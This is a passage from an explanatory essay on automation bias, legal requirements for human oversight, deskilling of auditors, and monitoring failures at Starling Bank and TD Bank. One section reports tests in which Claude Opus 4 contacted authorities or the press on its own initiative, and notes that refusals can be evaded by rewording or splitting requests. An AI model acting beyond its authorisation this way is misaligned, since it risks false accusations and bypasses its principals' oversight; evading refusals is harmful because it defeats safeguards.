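Auditors may prefer whichever response spares them work or an argument with the client, which could explain both sets of findings. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the auditors who inherited charts tended to skip the extra testing. In the other two experiments, auditors who discounted the AI proposed a smaller correction or let the client's figure stand. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, people will accept an AI's all-clear too readily and resist its warnings too much, and both errors benefit the firm under review.

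How a firm describes its AI also affects how much people rely on it. Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford compared algorithms that keep learning from new data with static ones, first among experienced auditors who were valuing a patent and then among people with business degrees. According to Gies Business' *Study* (2025), a summary from the University of Illinois's business school, both groups favoured the learning algorithm more strongly as the estimate became more uncertain. This may be reasonable, since such an algorithm can adapt. But it can also change after someone has tested it, and a reviewer will struggle to check an uncertain estimate in any other way.

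### Harsh errors and lenient ones

A large experiment outside auditing compared how people correct identical mistakes when they are attributed to a human or to an AI. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked more than 1,300 Greek teachers to grade a piece of student work in their own subject. Each teacher saw a suggested mark of five out of ten, supposedly from either an AI or a colleague, and a checklist of what the student had got right and wrong. The suggested mark was always wrong. It was too harsh in one version, where the work deserved an eight, and too lenient in the other, where the work deserved a two.

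When a suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct mark if the suggestion came from an AI rather than a colleague. An error of one point after a colleague's harsh suggestion would be 1.22 points after the same suggestion from an AI. When the suggestion was too lenient, its source made no significant difference. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports the researchers' explanation that teachers took harshness as a sign of a rigorous and capable system.

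In compliance work, a harsh error is a false accusation, such as wrongly flagging a payment as money laundering. A lenient error is a violation that the software misses. If compliance staff behave like these teachers, they will be slow to clear a wrongly flagged customer but no worse at catching an AI's lenient mistakes than a colleague's. But the teachers had a checklist that practically gave them the answer. A reviewer who receives a clean report usually has no such checklist and, as with the silent aid in the flight simulator, gets no hint that anything is missing.

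The teachers' opinions of AI were a poor guide to their behaviour. They rated it as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most didn't want to use it, yet they deferred to it more when it was harsh. Dolan adds that the pattern was strongest among younger, better educated and more tech-confident teachers, and companies might well choose similar people to oversee their AI. A firm therefore can't show that its reviewers are vigilant by asking them whether they trust the software.

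### How a weak check can go with better results

Suppose a bank has 1,000 files to review, and 50 of them contain a violation. A person working alone misses 30% of the violations, or 15. An AI misses 10%, or five, and a passive reviewer catches a fifth of those, or one. The reviewer adds very little, but the bank now misses four violations instead of 15.

Then the files change, perhaps because the bank launches a new kind of account or launderers find a new method, and the AI's miss rate rises to 60%. It now misses 30 violations, the reviewer catches six of them, and 24 remain.

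| Who checks the files | Missed at first | Caught by the reviewer | Missed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 15 | – | 15 |
| AI and passive reviewer, familiar cases | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI and passive reviewer, new kinds of case | 30 | 6 | 24 |

More generally, with *V* violations, an AI that misses a share *m* of them and a reviewer who catches a share *c* of what the AI missed,

$$\text{violations left} = V \times m \times (1 - c)$$

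With a passive reviewer (*c* = 0.2), the bank misses more than a person working alone would once the AI's miss rate passes 37.5%. This assumes the person would still miss only 30%, although new kinds of case would probably raise the person's miss rate too.

A careful reviewer who catches 70% of the AI's misses would leave an average of 1.5 violations among the familiar cases and nine among the new ones. Careful reading therefore catches an extra 2.5 violations per 1,000 files in ordinary times and an extra 15 after the change. The gain is smaller if the violations the AI misses are also the hardest for people to see. In ordinary times the careful reviewer has to read 955 cleared files to find three or four violations, or about one in every 270 files. Few people can stay alert for that, and a manager who wants to cut costs can point out that the reading hardly ever finds anything.

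Automation bias can therefore coexist with better results for years, while inattention is hard to distinguish from sensible reliance. The bank might not notice the change in its own figures either, because a drop from 46 violations found to 26 could look like an improvement in its customers' conduct. By then the reviewers may also be out of practice.

Such a change can also happen without criminals. If a compliance officer had checked a legal assistant's first fifty answers about the AI Act and found them all correct, the officer would have had good reason to stop checking. The officer could then have missed any out-of-date answers after the Act's deadlines moved in July 2026.

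### Laws that require a human

Legislators often respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to oversee it. The best-known example is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. The provider must build the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

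These duties do a fairly good job of covering overseers' skill and power to act. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and awareness of a bias is weak protection against it, as with the Greek teachers, who already distrusted AI.

Article 14 also applies to the product but usually not to the software that documents it. It covers the applicant-ranking system, but the agent that writes that system's Annex IV file generally isn't on the high-risk list. The Act's main human safeguard for the agent's work is the signature on the test reports, which someone can add in a second.

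Courts sometimes treat a decision as automated even when a person formally makes it. EU data protection law restricts decisions with serious effects on people that rest solely on automated processing. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The rule still applies if a bank clerk makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. The ruling protects people against companies that add a token human review to avoid a duty, but it doesn't make reviewers more careful.

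Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, objects to the whole approach of requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight in government. Green cites evidence that people can't reliably judge an algorithm's output and override it when it is wrong, as these policies ask them to. Green argues that the policies therefore give little protection but make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use, so agencies may adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the clerk who approved the output rather than on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

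Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and decide whether to approve the system.

The first step of the argument is too strong if it means that human review always fails. Even the passive reviewer in the bank example cuts missed violations from five to four, and auditors who received Sam's memo raised the alarm more than twice as often as those who didn't. But the results depend heavily on the set-up, which supports Green's remedy. If a one-page memo can make such a difference, an agency can't know whether its own arrangement works until it tests it. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teachers' experiment, told Dolan that the effectiveness of human oversight "tends to get assumed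 rather than tested".

Requiring proof in advance also has a drawback, because while the bank gathers evidence about its reviewers, people working alone go on missing 15 violations in every 1,000 files instead of four. Green might accept this delay for a government algorithm that decides who gets welfare or bail, because a bad system there can do great harm. The delay is harder to justify for software that drafts a procedure. A private company also can't put its compliance tools to a public vote. But a regulator could still adopt half of the proposal by asking firms what share of the AI's errors their reviewers catch, and how they know.

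The point about blame applies directly to companies. A manager who has ten minutes to sign a 200-page test report is responsible for it but does not have time to check it. If the report is wrong, the firm can truthfully say that a competent human approved it.

### Proof that somebody checked

Many compliance teams don't seem to check the AI's work at all. In a survey of multinational companies, 40% of compliance teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review (Wright, 2026, *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*). These teams have a lot to keep up with. Enhesa, a company that tracks regulation, counted 22,000 regulatory changes last year and another 15,000 so far this year.

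Compliance teams that don't check their AI's output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026). This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show whether checking reduces fines, or by how much. An understaffed team may skip checks and also break rules for reasons unrelated to AI. Heavily regulated companies face more fines and have more guidance to read, so they may rely on AI more. Fines also tend to arrive years after the conduct they punish, so some may be for conduct that predates the company's use of AI. "Three times" could mean 30% against 10% or 3% against 1%, and the difference would matter a lot to a manager deciding how many reviewers to employ.

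Failing to check work can become a legal problem. *A Policy Is Not Evidence* (Kavalir, 2026) describes a federal case in Tennessee in which Reaves Law Firm filed a motion that, according to the other side, contained invented quotations and cited cases that didn't support its arguments. Reaves responded with two more filings, and its opponents found similar faults in those. The judge ordered the firm to say whether the cases and quotations were real and what steps it had taken to verify them before citing them.

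The Reaves firm had no record of any verification. It produced an internal email with the subject line "Mandatory Ethical AI Training & Reporting Protocols for All Staff", which one person had sent to two others, but it didn't show that anyone else had received the email or that any training had taken place. The firm also pointed out that its general counsel had left. The court replied that the firm's namesake had signed the filings, and it sanctioned the firm under Rule 11, which is nearly ninety years old and holds lawyers responsible for what they sign.

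Kavalir warns organisations that an AI policy's promise of human review is only an assertion until they can show who reviewed what, when, and with what result. He advises companies to define which decisions need review, record each review as it happens, put a named person in charge, and stop when they receive a warning. Reaves's clearest failure was not stopping, since it filed two more documents after its opponents had complained about the first.

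Records made at the time would help an overseer more than an email about training, but they can also become symbolic compliance. If the software requires reviewers to tick a box marked "verified" before they can close a file, every closed file will have a tick. Some systems can also log how long a document was open. Four seconds for a 200-page report is good evidence that nobody read it, but forty minutes shows only that it was open.

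A more direct method is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Airports do this with security staff, using X-ray software that occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a passenger's bag. A bank could slip 20 files with known violations into the month's cleared files. If the reviewer catches four, the estimated catch rate is 20%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If the reviewer catches 48 of 240 over a year, the range narrows to about 15% to 26%. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which may help them stay alert. But the bank can only plant kinds of errors it has already thought of. A reviewer may learn to catch all of those and still miss the new kind of case on which the AI fails.

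## What happens to skills, jobs and dissent

Planting errors in a file shows how many of them a reviewer catches, but it doesn't teach anyone to catch them. Compliance officers and auditors have mostly learned to catch errors by doing the work themselves for years, and AI is now taking over part of that work. Automation may also leave fewer employees who know what their company has done and could object to it.

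### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling means losing a skill, or never developing it, because a machine does the work that exercised it. Suppose a compliance officer at the applicant-ranking firm wrote ten Annex IV files by hand and then spends five years approving an agent's files. The officer may forget how to decide which groups of applicants to test. A recruit who has only approved the agent's files never learned how to decide this.

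*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a medical article, uses "deskilling" only for losing a skill one already had, as the officer does, and "never-skilling" for failing to acquire it, as the recruit does. It also uses "mis-skilling" for learning the machine's mistakes. If the agent's files always leave out a firm's duties as a deployer, a recruit who reads a hundred of them may conclude that there are no such duties.

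A firm can detect a compliance officer's loss of skill by giving the officer the same kind of test before and after the AI agent arrives. A recruit has no earlier score, so the firm would need to compare recruits who trained with the agent to recruits who trained without it. Once every firm uses agents, recruits who trained without one will be hard to find.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) argues that forgetting a skill becomes a problem when people remain accountable for a task they no longer understand, like a manager who signs a test report without knowing how to run the test. Forgetting does no harm if nobody needs the skill any more. The researchers studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to automate one of its processes. When the firm switched to a less automated program, its accountants could no longer carry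 out the process.

Neither the accountants nor their managers had acknowledged the loss. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute it to a vicious circle. Reliable software made people complacent, so they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less closely. This left them more dependent on the software. A study of one firm can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that a firm can lose a skill without any drop in the quality of its daily work.

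### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers were studying this problem long before language models. In 1998 Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the theory of technology dominance, partly to explain why big professional firms had largely abandoned expert systems, programs that made specialists' knowledge available to other staff. Dominance means that the user defers to the system instead of working with it. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) lists the eight original propositions, summarized below.

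1. Among people with low to moderate experience, those with less experience rely on the system more.
2. People rely on it more when the task is complex.
3. Experienced people with a complex task rely on it more if they know the system well.
4. They also rely on it more if it approaches the problem as they do.
5. When the system's level of expertise doesn't match the user's, less expert users run a greater risk of deciding badly.
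6. When the levels match, relying on the system improves decisions.
7. Continued use deskills people in the work the system supports.
8. Widespread, long-term use slows the growth of knowledge in the whole field.

Novices rely on the system because they have no other way to solve the problem, and they can't tell when its advice is wrong. Experts can tell, so they should decide better with the system than without it. But experts who leave routine cases to the system go for long periods without practice. According to the theory's 2022 extension, this makes them more like novices and exposes them to the same risks. The theory therefore counts against replacing experienced staff with juniors and an AI system to save money.

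The first four propositions have the best support. Clark Hampton tested them together in a 2005 experiment and found support for all but the third, which the experiment couldn't assess because every participant claimed to know the system well. The eighth is very hard to test because there is no agreed measure of whether a profession's knowledge has stopped growing.

Some direct evidence supports the seventh. In an experiment by McCall and others (2008), one group of management accountants learned with a searchable computer system and another with printed materials. The computer group did better on projects while learning, but several weeks later, without any materials, it remembered less and performed worse. Dowling and others (2008) asked auditors from several firms to identify a client's risks by hand. Auditors whose firms used highly restrictive software, which dictates the steps of an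 audit, did significantly worse than those from firms with looser software. The firms may have differed in other ways, such as whom they hired, so the software may not explain the whole gap.

Some software teaches its users, though. *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018) describes promising early results from systems that arrange information on screen the way experts group it and explain their advice at the user's level. Junior insolvency staff also came to understand their field better by using software that re-enacted twelve real cases. An AI agent could teach a recruit by asking which groups to test before it shows its own list. But this would take longer, and firms buy the agent to save time.

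### What audit firms say

Audit firms believe they have the risk to skills under control. For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed fourteen people, including seven audit partners; most of the others also worked at audit firms. The interviewees said that the tools were limited to narrow tasks and that junior staff received training. They also said that using the tools was optional, although managers who declined to use one had to explain why. None of the interviews revealed an actual loss of competence.

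One partner described a dilemma that these measures don't solve. If auditors give AI only a small share of the routine work, it won't learn enough to work well. If they give it tasks that need a lot of judgement, they lose the experience of doing those tasks. The same partner was relaxed about juniors losing the skills for repetitive work, because those skills may become obsolete and juniors are learning new technical ones. This could be right for copying figures from invoices. It is less convincing for comparing invoices with contracts, because that work, though tedious, teaches junior auditors what a suspicious invoice looks like.

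Interviews are a poor way to detect this kind of loss. The accountants in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' case would also have said everything was fine, and partners have a commercial reason to be reassuring. Seethamraju and Hecimovic acknowledge that their findings may look optimistic compared with the research on older decision aids, and they call for evidence from other people, including the companies being audited.

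### Endoscopists after AI

The strongest measurements come from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen while the doctor works.

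Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at examinations that Polish doctors carried out without AI, before and after their clinics began to use it routinely. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the share of these examinations in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats the result as a warning sign rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. For example, doctors may have been busier in the second period, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas.

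A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that tracks the adenoma rate.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
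|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more with AI. After the AI was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the start, so they had neither lost nor gained skill. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly in any phase.

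The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. The trial was small enough that its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the size of the Polish decline. AI also didn't help these doctors find more, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. No group of trainees worked without AI throughout, so the trial can't show whether the inexperienced doctors would have learned more without it.

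Research on trainees has been more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and others, interprets the study's findings as a sign of lasting learning.

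Compliance work differs from colonoscopy in ways that probably make deskilling more likely. The doctor still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel, whereas a manager who approves an agent's file may do none of the work behind it. Colonoscopy also has a score that can show a decline within months, while few compliance departments know what share of violations their staff would find unaided. But knowledge of the law may fade more slowly than the habit of scanning an image. The medical studies make deskilling in compliance plausible, but its extent can't be estimated from them.

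### Fewer auditors or more

Novices can't learn on the job if firms stop hiring them. Two large studies of American audit firms reached opposite conclusions about whether this is happening, although both found that AI use was associated with better audits.

Fedyk and colleagues (2022) used more than 310,000 online career profiles to count AI specialists at 36 large audit firms. Where the specialists' share of staff had grown by one standard deviation more over three years, clients were 5% less likely to restate their accounts later. A restatement usually means that the auditor missed a mistake. But those firms also had 3.6% fewer accounting staff after three years and 7.1% fewer after four. The decline was concentrated among juniors, whose numbers were 5.7% lower after three years and 11.8% lower after four. The numbers of managers and partners did not change significantly.

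Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, compared individual offices that had hired at least one AI specialist with offices that had none. The number of auditors rose by 4.3% in the first group relative to the second, and most of the additional auditors were junior or mid-level. Job advertisements from the offices with AI specialists also asked more often for soft skills, which Law and Shen define to include cognitive skills and customer service.

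| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Compared | 36 firms | 648 offices of 163 firms |
| Measure of AI | Growth in the share of AI specialists | Whether the office had hired one |
| Accounting staff | 3.6% fewer after three years, 7.1% after four | 4.3% more auditors |
| Audit fees | Slightly lower | No evidence of a fall |

Law and Shen doubt the earlier result. They point out that Fedyk and colleagues measured growth in staff, so the result could reflect slower growth rather than a shrinking workforce. A firm that would have grown by 10% may have grown by 6.4%. When Law and Shen repeated the analysis, they also found that the result depended on how the analysis controlled for firm size and Big Four membership, which are closely correlated.

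Both findings could still be true. Suppose a firm has two offices with 100 auditors each, and only the first hires an AI specialist. Four years later, the first has 98 auditors and the second has 94. The first office has 4.3% more auditors than the second, but the firm has lost 4% of its auditors. This could happen if the specialist built tools that saved labour in both offices while new clients went mainly to the first. The partners whom both teams interviewed agreed that firms develop AI tools centrally, so an office without specialists may still use AI.

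Cause and effect are uncertain in both studies. A growing office has more money to hire AI specialists, so growth may have led to the hiring rather than the reverse. Law and Shen tried to rule this out by using the local supply of AI talent to predict which offices would hire, but cities with more AI talent may also have more business for auditors. In Fedyk and colleagues' data, a standard deviation was only about seven AI specialists per 10,000 employees. Such a small group seems unlikely to have displaced hundreds of accountants by itself, and its size may partly reflect a wider reorganisation.

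None of the eleven partners Law and Shen interviewed said AI had replaced auditors or would do so. However, one of the seventeen partners in the other study expected an average auditor to handle up to ten clients, compared with three a decade earlier. Firms can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer graduates as they grow. Both data sets end in 2019, when audit AI mostly looked for anomalies in transactions. Today's models can also read contracts and draft conclusions, so they can do much more of a junior auditor's job, and the effect on junior hiring could now be larger than either study found.

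### Where overseers learn the work

A shortage of trained juniors would eventually affect regulators too. The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, recruits its inspectors largely from experienced auditors, and other regulators and independent evaluators also hire people who learned the work at the kind of firm they now examine. The audit firm pays for that training, and the regulator benefits without having to plan for it.

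The shortage would reach regulators years after audit firms cut hiring. Suppose the firms hire 1,000 graduates a year, and 50 of them move to regulators ten years later. If the firms cut their intake to 500 this year, regulators will still get 50 auditors a year for the next decade and then only 25. By then, the firms will have few people left who could train a larger intake. Sutton and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a travel agent who could still compete with AI because of thirty years' experience. New agents would have no way to acquire that experience.

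Regulators may need fewer inspectors if AI does part of the inspecting, and they could train their own recruits. But an inspector who has never prepared a file by hand will find it harder to notice what an AI-written file leaves out. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant autopilot use could weaken their skills. An audit firm could similarly have juniors prepare one file in ten without AI. The firm would pay the whole cost, but its competitors and the regulator would get part of the benefit, so firms will probably do less of this than oversight requires.

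Losing skills can also leave a regulator unable to act, because it can order a bank to switch off a faulty monitoring system only if someone can do the monitoring without it. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, uses the term "capacity dissolution" for the loss of an institution's ability to explain, contest or repair the work it delegates. Yao argues that this can happen even if the AI performs perfectly and a few specialists keep their skills, because being able to refuse a system is of little use when nothing can replace it. The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens, but it explains why better AI wouldn't remove the problem, since someone would still have to decide what the system is for and whether to keep it.

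### Staff as witnesses

Compliance staff also matter to oversight because they can notice misconduct. To send a regulator a misleading report, a company traditionally needs someone to select the figures, someone to write the text and someone to sign it. Any of them can refuse, object to the board or tell an outsider. If an AI agent selects the figures and writes the text, only the person who signs can do this, and that person may know only what the agent wrote.

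Suppose 20 employees see evidence of a fraud and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one reports it. With two employees, the chance is about 10%. Real colleagues influence each other, and a witness may feel more responsible when there are two than when there are 20, so the difference could be smaller. Automation can help a witness by leaving detailed logs, which are better evidence than an employee's memory if the employee can access them.

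Employees uncover a good deal of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. The study counted employees of every kind, so it doesn't show how much compliance staff contribute. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or being given significantly different duties as a result of speaking up.

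Compliance staff depend on the company for their salaries, so some may stay silent about what they witness. Automating the job of someone who would never have objected does not weaken oversight in this respect. But nobody can tell in advance who would have objected, including the managers who decide which jobs to automate.

### The departures and dismissals at OpenAI

AI developers rely on such people too, and a 2026 dispute at OpenAI showed how hard it can be for outsiders to judge what happens to them. In October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not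 about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

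By then David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right about the dismissals. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while having a valid concern. If the researchers are right, staff who talk to an evaluator risk their jobs. Even if the company is right, its rules limit what an evaluator can learn from staff, and the evaluator can't easily check whether those limits are reasonable.

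Neither account blames automation, but Robinson's departure is still relevant to it. When the person responsible for a company's safety reports resigns, outsiders have a reason to read those reports more closely, and there might have been no resignation if an agent had written them.

### Whether an AI system could refuse or report

Supporters of automation can reply that AI systems might object too. An agent has no income or career to protect, and it may read every file in a case where an employee would have seen only a few. It could refuse to report a test that nobody ran, or alert the board or a regulator.

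Models have already done something like this in tests. The AI company Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model sometimes contacted the authorities or the press when users were committing serious wrongdoing, it had access to tools such as email, and its instructions told it to take the initiative. Anthropic did not present this as a feature. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its models should behave, allows Claude to refuse to take part in wrongdoing. But Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, partly because it thinks the model's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for such reports.

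An agent usually knows only what is in front of it, so it may not be able to distinguish fraud from a training exercise or from an odd-looking payment that the legal department has approved. Someone who wants to hurt a competitor could also feed the competitor's agent forged documents. Even a low rate of false accusations would produce many of them across millions of conversations, and each could expose an innocent person to an investigation.

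For an AI model, refusing is safer than reporting, but a company can easily get around a refusal. A manager can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or switch to a more compliant model. Replacing an employee who refuses takes longer, and the former employee still knows what happened. Whistleblower laws protect employees from retaliation, but nothing comparable stops a company from reconfiguring a model that objects too often.

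Twenty copies of one model with the same instructions will also tend to make the same decision about the same evidence, without the different experiences and loyalties that twenty employees would bring to it. If the model overlooks a type of fraud, it may do so at every company that uses the model.

A more limited arrangement would avoid some of these problems. A law could require compliance agents to record each refusal and serious concern in a log that the company can't edit, and to send the most serious ones to a named person on the board or at the regulator. A human would investigate before anyone was accused. The investigator would need enough skill to recognise a real concern among the false alarms, and enough independence to pursue it.

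## Automated checks that fail without anyone noticing

An AI agent can record concerns only about things it has examined. An empty log at the end of the month may mean that nothing was wrong, or that the agent never received the files that contained a problem. A board member who reads only the log can't tell which is the case.

### How a check comes to cover less than people think

Some checks have the wrong scope from the start. Suppose the monitoring agent at the applicant-ranking firm reads logs from the firm's website but not from its mobile app. Every report is accurate for website applicants, but a manager who reads "no incidents" will probably assume the report covers all applicants.

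Much compliance software also checks records against a list, such as one of sanctioned people or high-risk countries. If nobody updates the list, the software keeps working as designed but misses every new entry.

Firms may also set thresholds to fit the staff they have. If a system produces 500 alerts a week and the team can review only 200, a manager can raise the threshold until 200 remain. The share of alerts that staff review on time then rises from 40% to 100%, but nobody looks at the other 300 cases. That may be sensible if nearly all of them were false alarms, but the firm would have to check a sample to find out.

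Conditions can also change while the system stays the same. Rules that suited a bank with 40,000 customers may not suit it once it has three million, many of whom receive money from abroad.

### Starling Bank and the 39 names

Starling, a British bank that operates through a smartphone app, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. British banks must not deal with people under financial sanctions, so they use software to compare customers' details with the Treasury's public list of those people. In September 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling £29 million, partly because its screening software had not worked properly for years.

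According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a wrong setting dating from July 2017 meant that Starling's screening software compared customers only with sanctioned people who were British citizens or residents, 39 of the 3,088 people on the list (about 1.3%). Starling's compliance department discovered the fault in January 2023 while reviewing the whole screening process. By then the software had produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. After correcting the setting, the bank rescreened its 3.5 million active customers and got about 48,000 alerts. Most were presumably false matches between people with similar names, but at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

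Seven months without an alert should have been a warning. In the later screening, about one customer in 73 triggered an alert. At that rate, 50,000 new customers would produce nearly 700 alerts. But Starling kept no figures on alert volumes and had no record that anyone had tested the settings. It also screened customers only once every 14 days, an interval it had kept from when it was a much smaller bank.

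The FCA had raised the narrow scope with Starling in March 2021. It wrote that the bank was screening customers only against sanctioned people known to live in the UK or have links to it, which contradicted the bank's own policy. It also noted that Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk of missing someone who had recently moved to the country. As the notice describes it, the letter didn't mention how few names this left. A figure of 39 out of 3,088 might have prompted a faster response.

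Management contributed to a second failure. In September 2021 Starling agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers until it had improved its controls, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts. The engineers who had to change the bank's systems did not know about the restriction, and internal audit did not learn of it until late 2022. An outside consultancy found that senior managers disagreed about who was responsible for it. One control failed to update, which allowed 294 people to open new accounts after the bank had removed them over financial crime concerns.

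The remedy included more automation. Breaches fell sharply after Starling Bank introduced daily checks in 2023, which it later automated. The bank accepted the FCA's findings in full and apologised (Starling Bank, 2024).

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a much bigger gap in its monitoring for money laundering, and many of its staff knew about it. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as part of its guilty plea in 2024, its software did not monitor 92% of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value.

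The bank had excluded most cheques, domestic electronic transfers and transfers between its own accounts from monitoring since about 2011, and never systematically reviewed that decision. Nobody updated the list of highest-risk countries after 2013. Managers approved changes to the thresholds for those countries only if the changes would reduce false alarms or have no effect. Over about a decade, the bank added no new monitoring rules and removed at least nine.

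Even where monitoring existed, it could be useless. In 2017 TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and in 2020 it added Zelle payments to two existing rules that flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD limited personal customers to $10,000 of Zelle activity in 30 days, so the rules could hardly ever apply. In July 2021 the bank's executives told its regulator that they were monitoring Zelle with these rules. This was literally true, but an examiner who asked only whether monitoring existed would not have learned whether it worked.

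Another rule flagged large cash deposits by businesses until TD switched it off in 2011. TD intended to adjust the rule and switch it back on, but left it off until late 2022. In that time, one group of launderers deposited over $122 million in cash into a single account without triggering any automated alerts, while the old rule would have raised about 161.

Cost was a large part of the reason. Executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year. The bank spent less on American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. Employees several times proposed ways to close the gaps, and internal auditors, consultants and regulators all criticised the monitoring. The failure was therefore hidden mainly from outsiders, to whom parts of the programme "appeared adequate on paper".

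Branch staff often noticed what the software missed. A launderer they knew as David moved about $474 million through the bank, much of it in cash, and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Some employees reported him or his associates' accounts anyway. The understaffed team that received these reports told branches they didn't need to keep reporting the same customers unless something changed, and several employees concluded the bank had accepted the risk. The executive in charge of American anti-money-laundering compliance also received regular reports flagging companies in David's network, but didn't read them carefully because he or she assumed other executives received them too. Nobody else received them.

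Law enforcement eventually exposed much of the laundering. In April 2022, it alerted TD to the group with the $122 million, 13 months after the group had opened its accounts. In October 2023, it arrested an employee who had helped another group. According to the Department of Justice, the bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties.

The two banks needed different remedies because Starling lacked basic tests, whereas TD's managers had plenty of warnings and didn't act on them. An examiner could have uncovered much of the problem at either bank by asking what share of the list or the transactions its software covered.

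### Where machine learning found more

The software in both failures relied on fixed rules and settings, so neither is evidence against machine learning. Google Cloud announced in 2023 that its anti-money-laundering product, which uses machine learning, had helped another bank, HSBC, find two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity while cutting the number of alerts by more than 60%. If the old system had raised 1,000 alerts and 20 were worth reporting, the new one would raise fewer than 400, of which 40 to 80 would be worth reporting. The share of alerts worth reporting would rise from 2% to more than 10%.

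Google was selling a product, but there is also academic evidence. In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (2020), Jullum, Løland and colleagues trained a model on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. The data included cases the bank had reported to the authorities, alerts its investigators had dismissed, and ordinary transactions nobody had investigated. The model outperformed the bank's existing method of choosing which transactions to investigate. Leaving out the dismissed alerts or the ordinary transactions could make the results worse.

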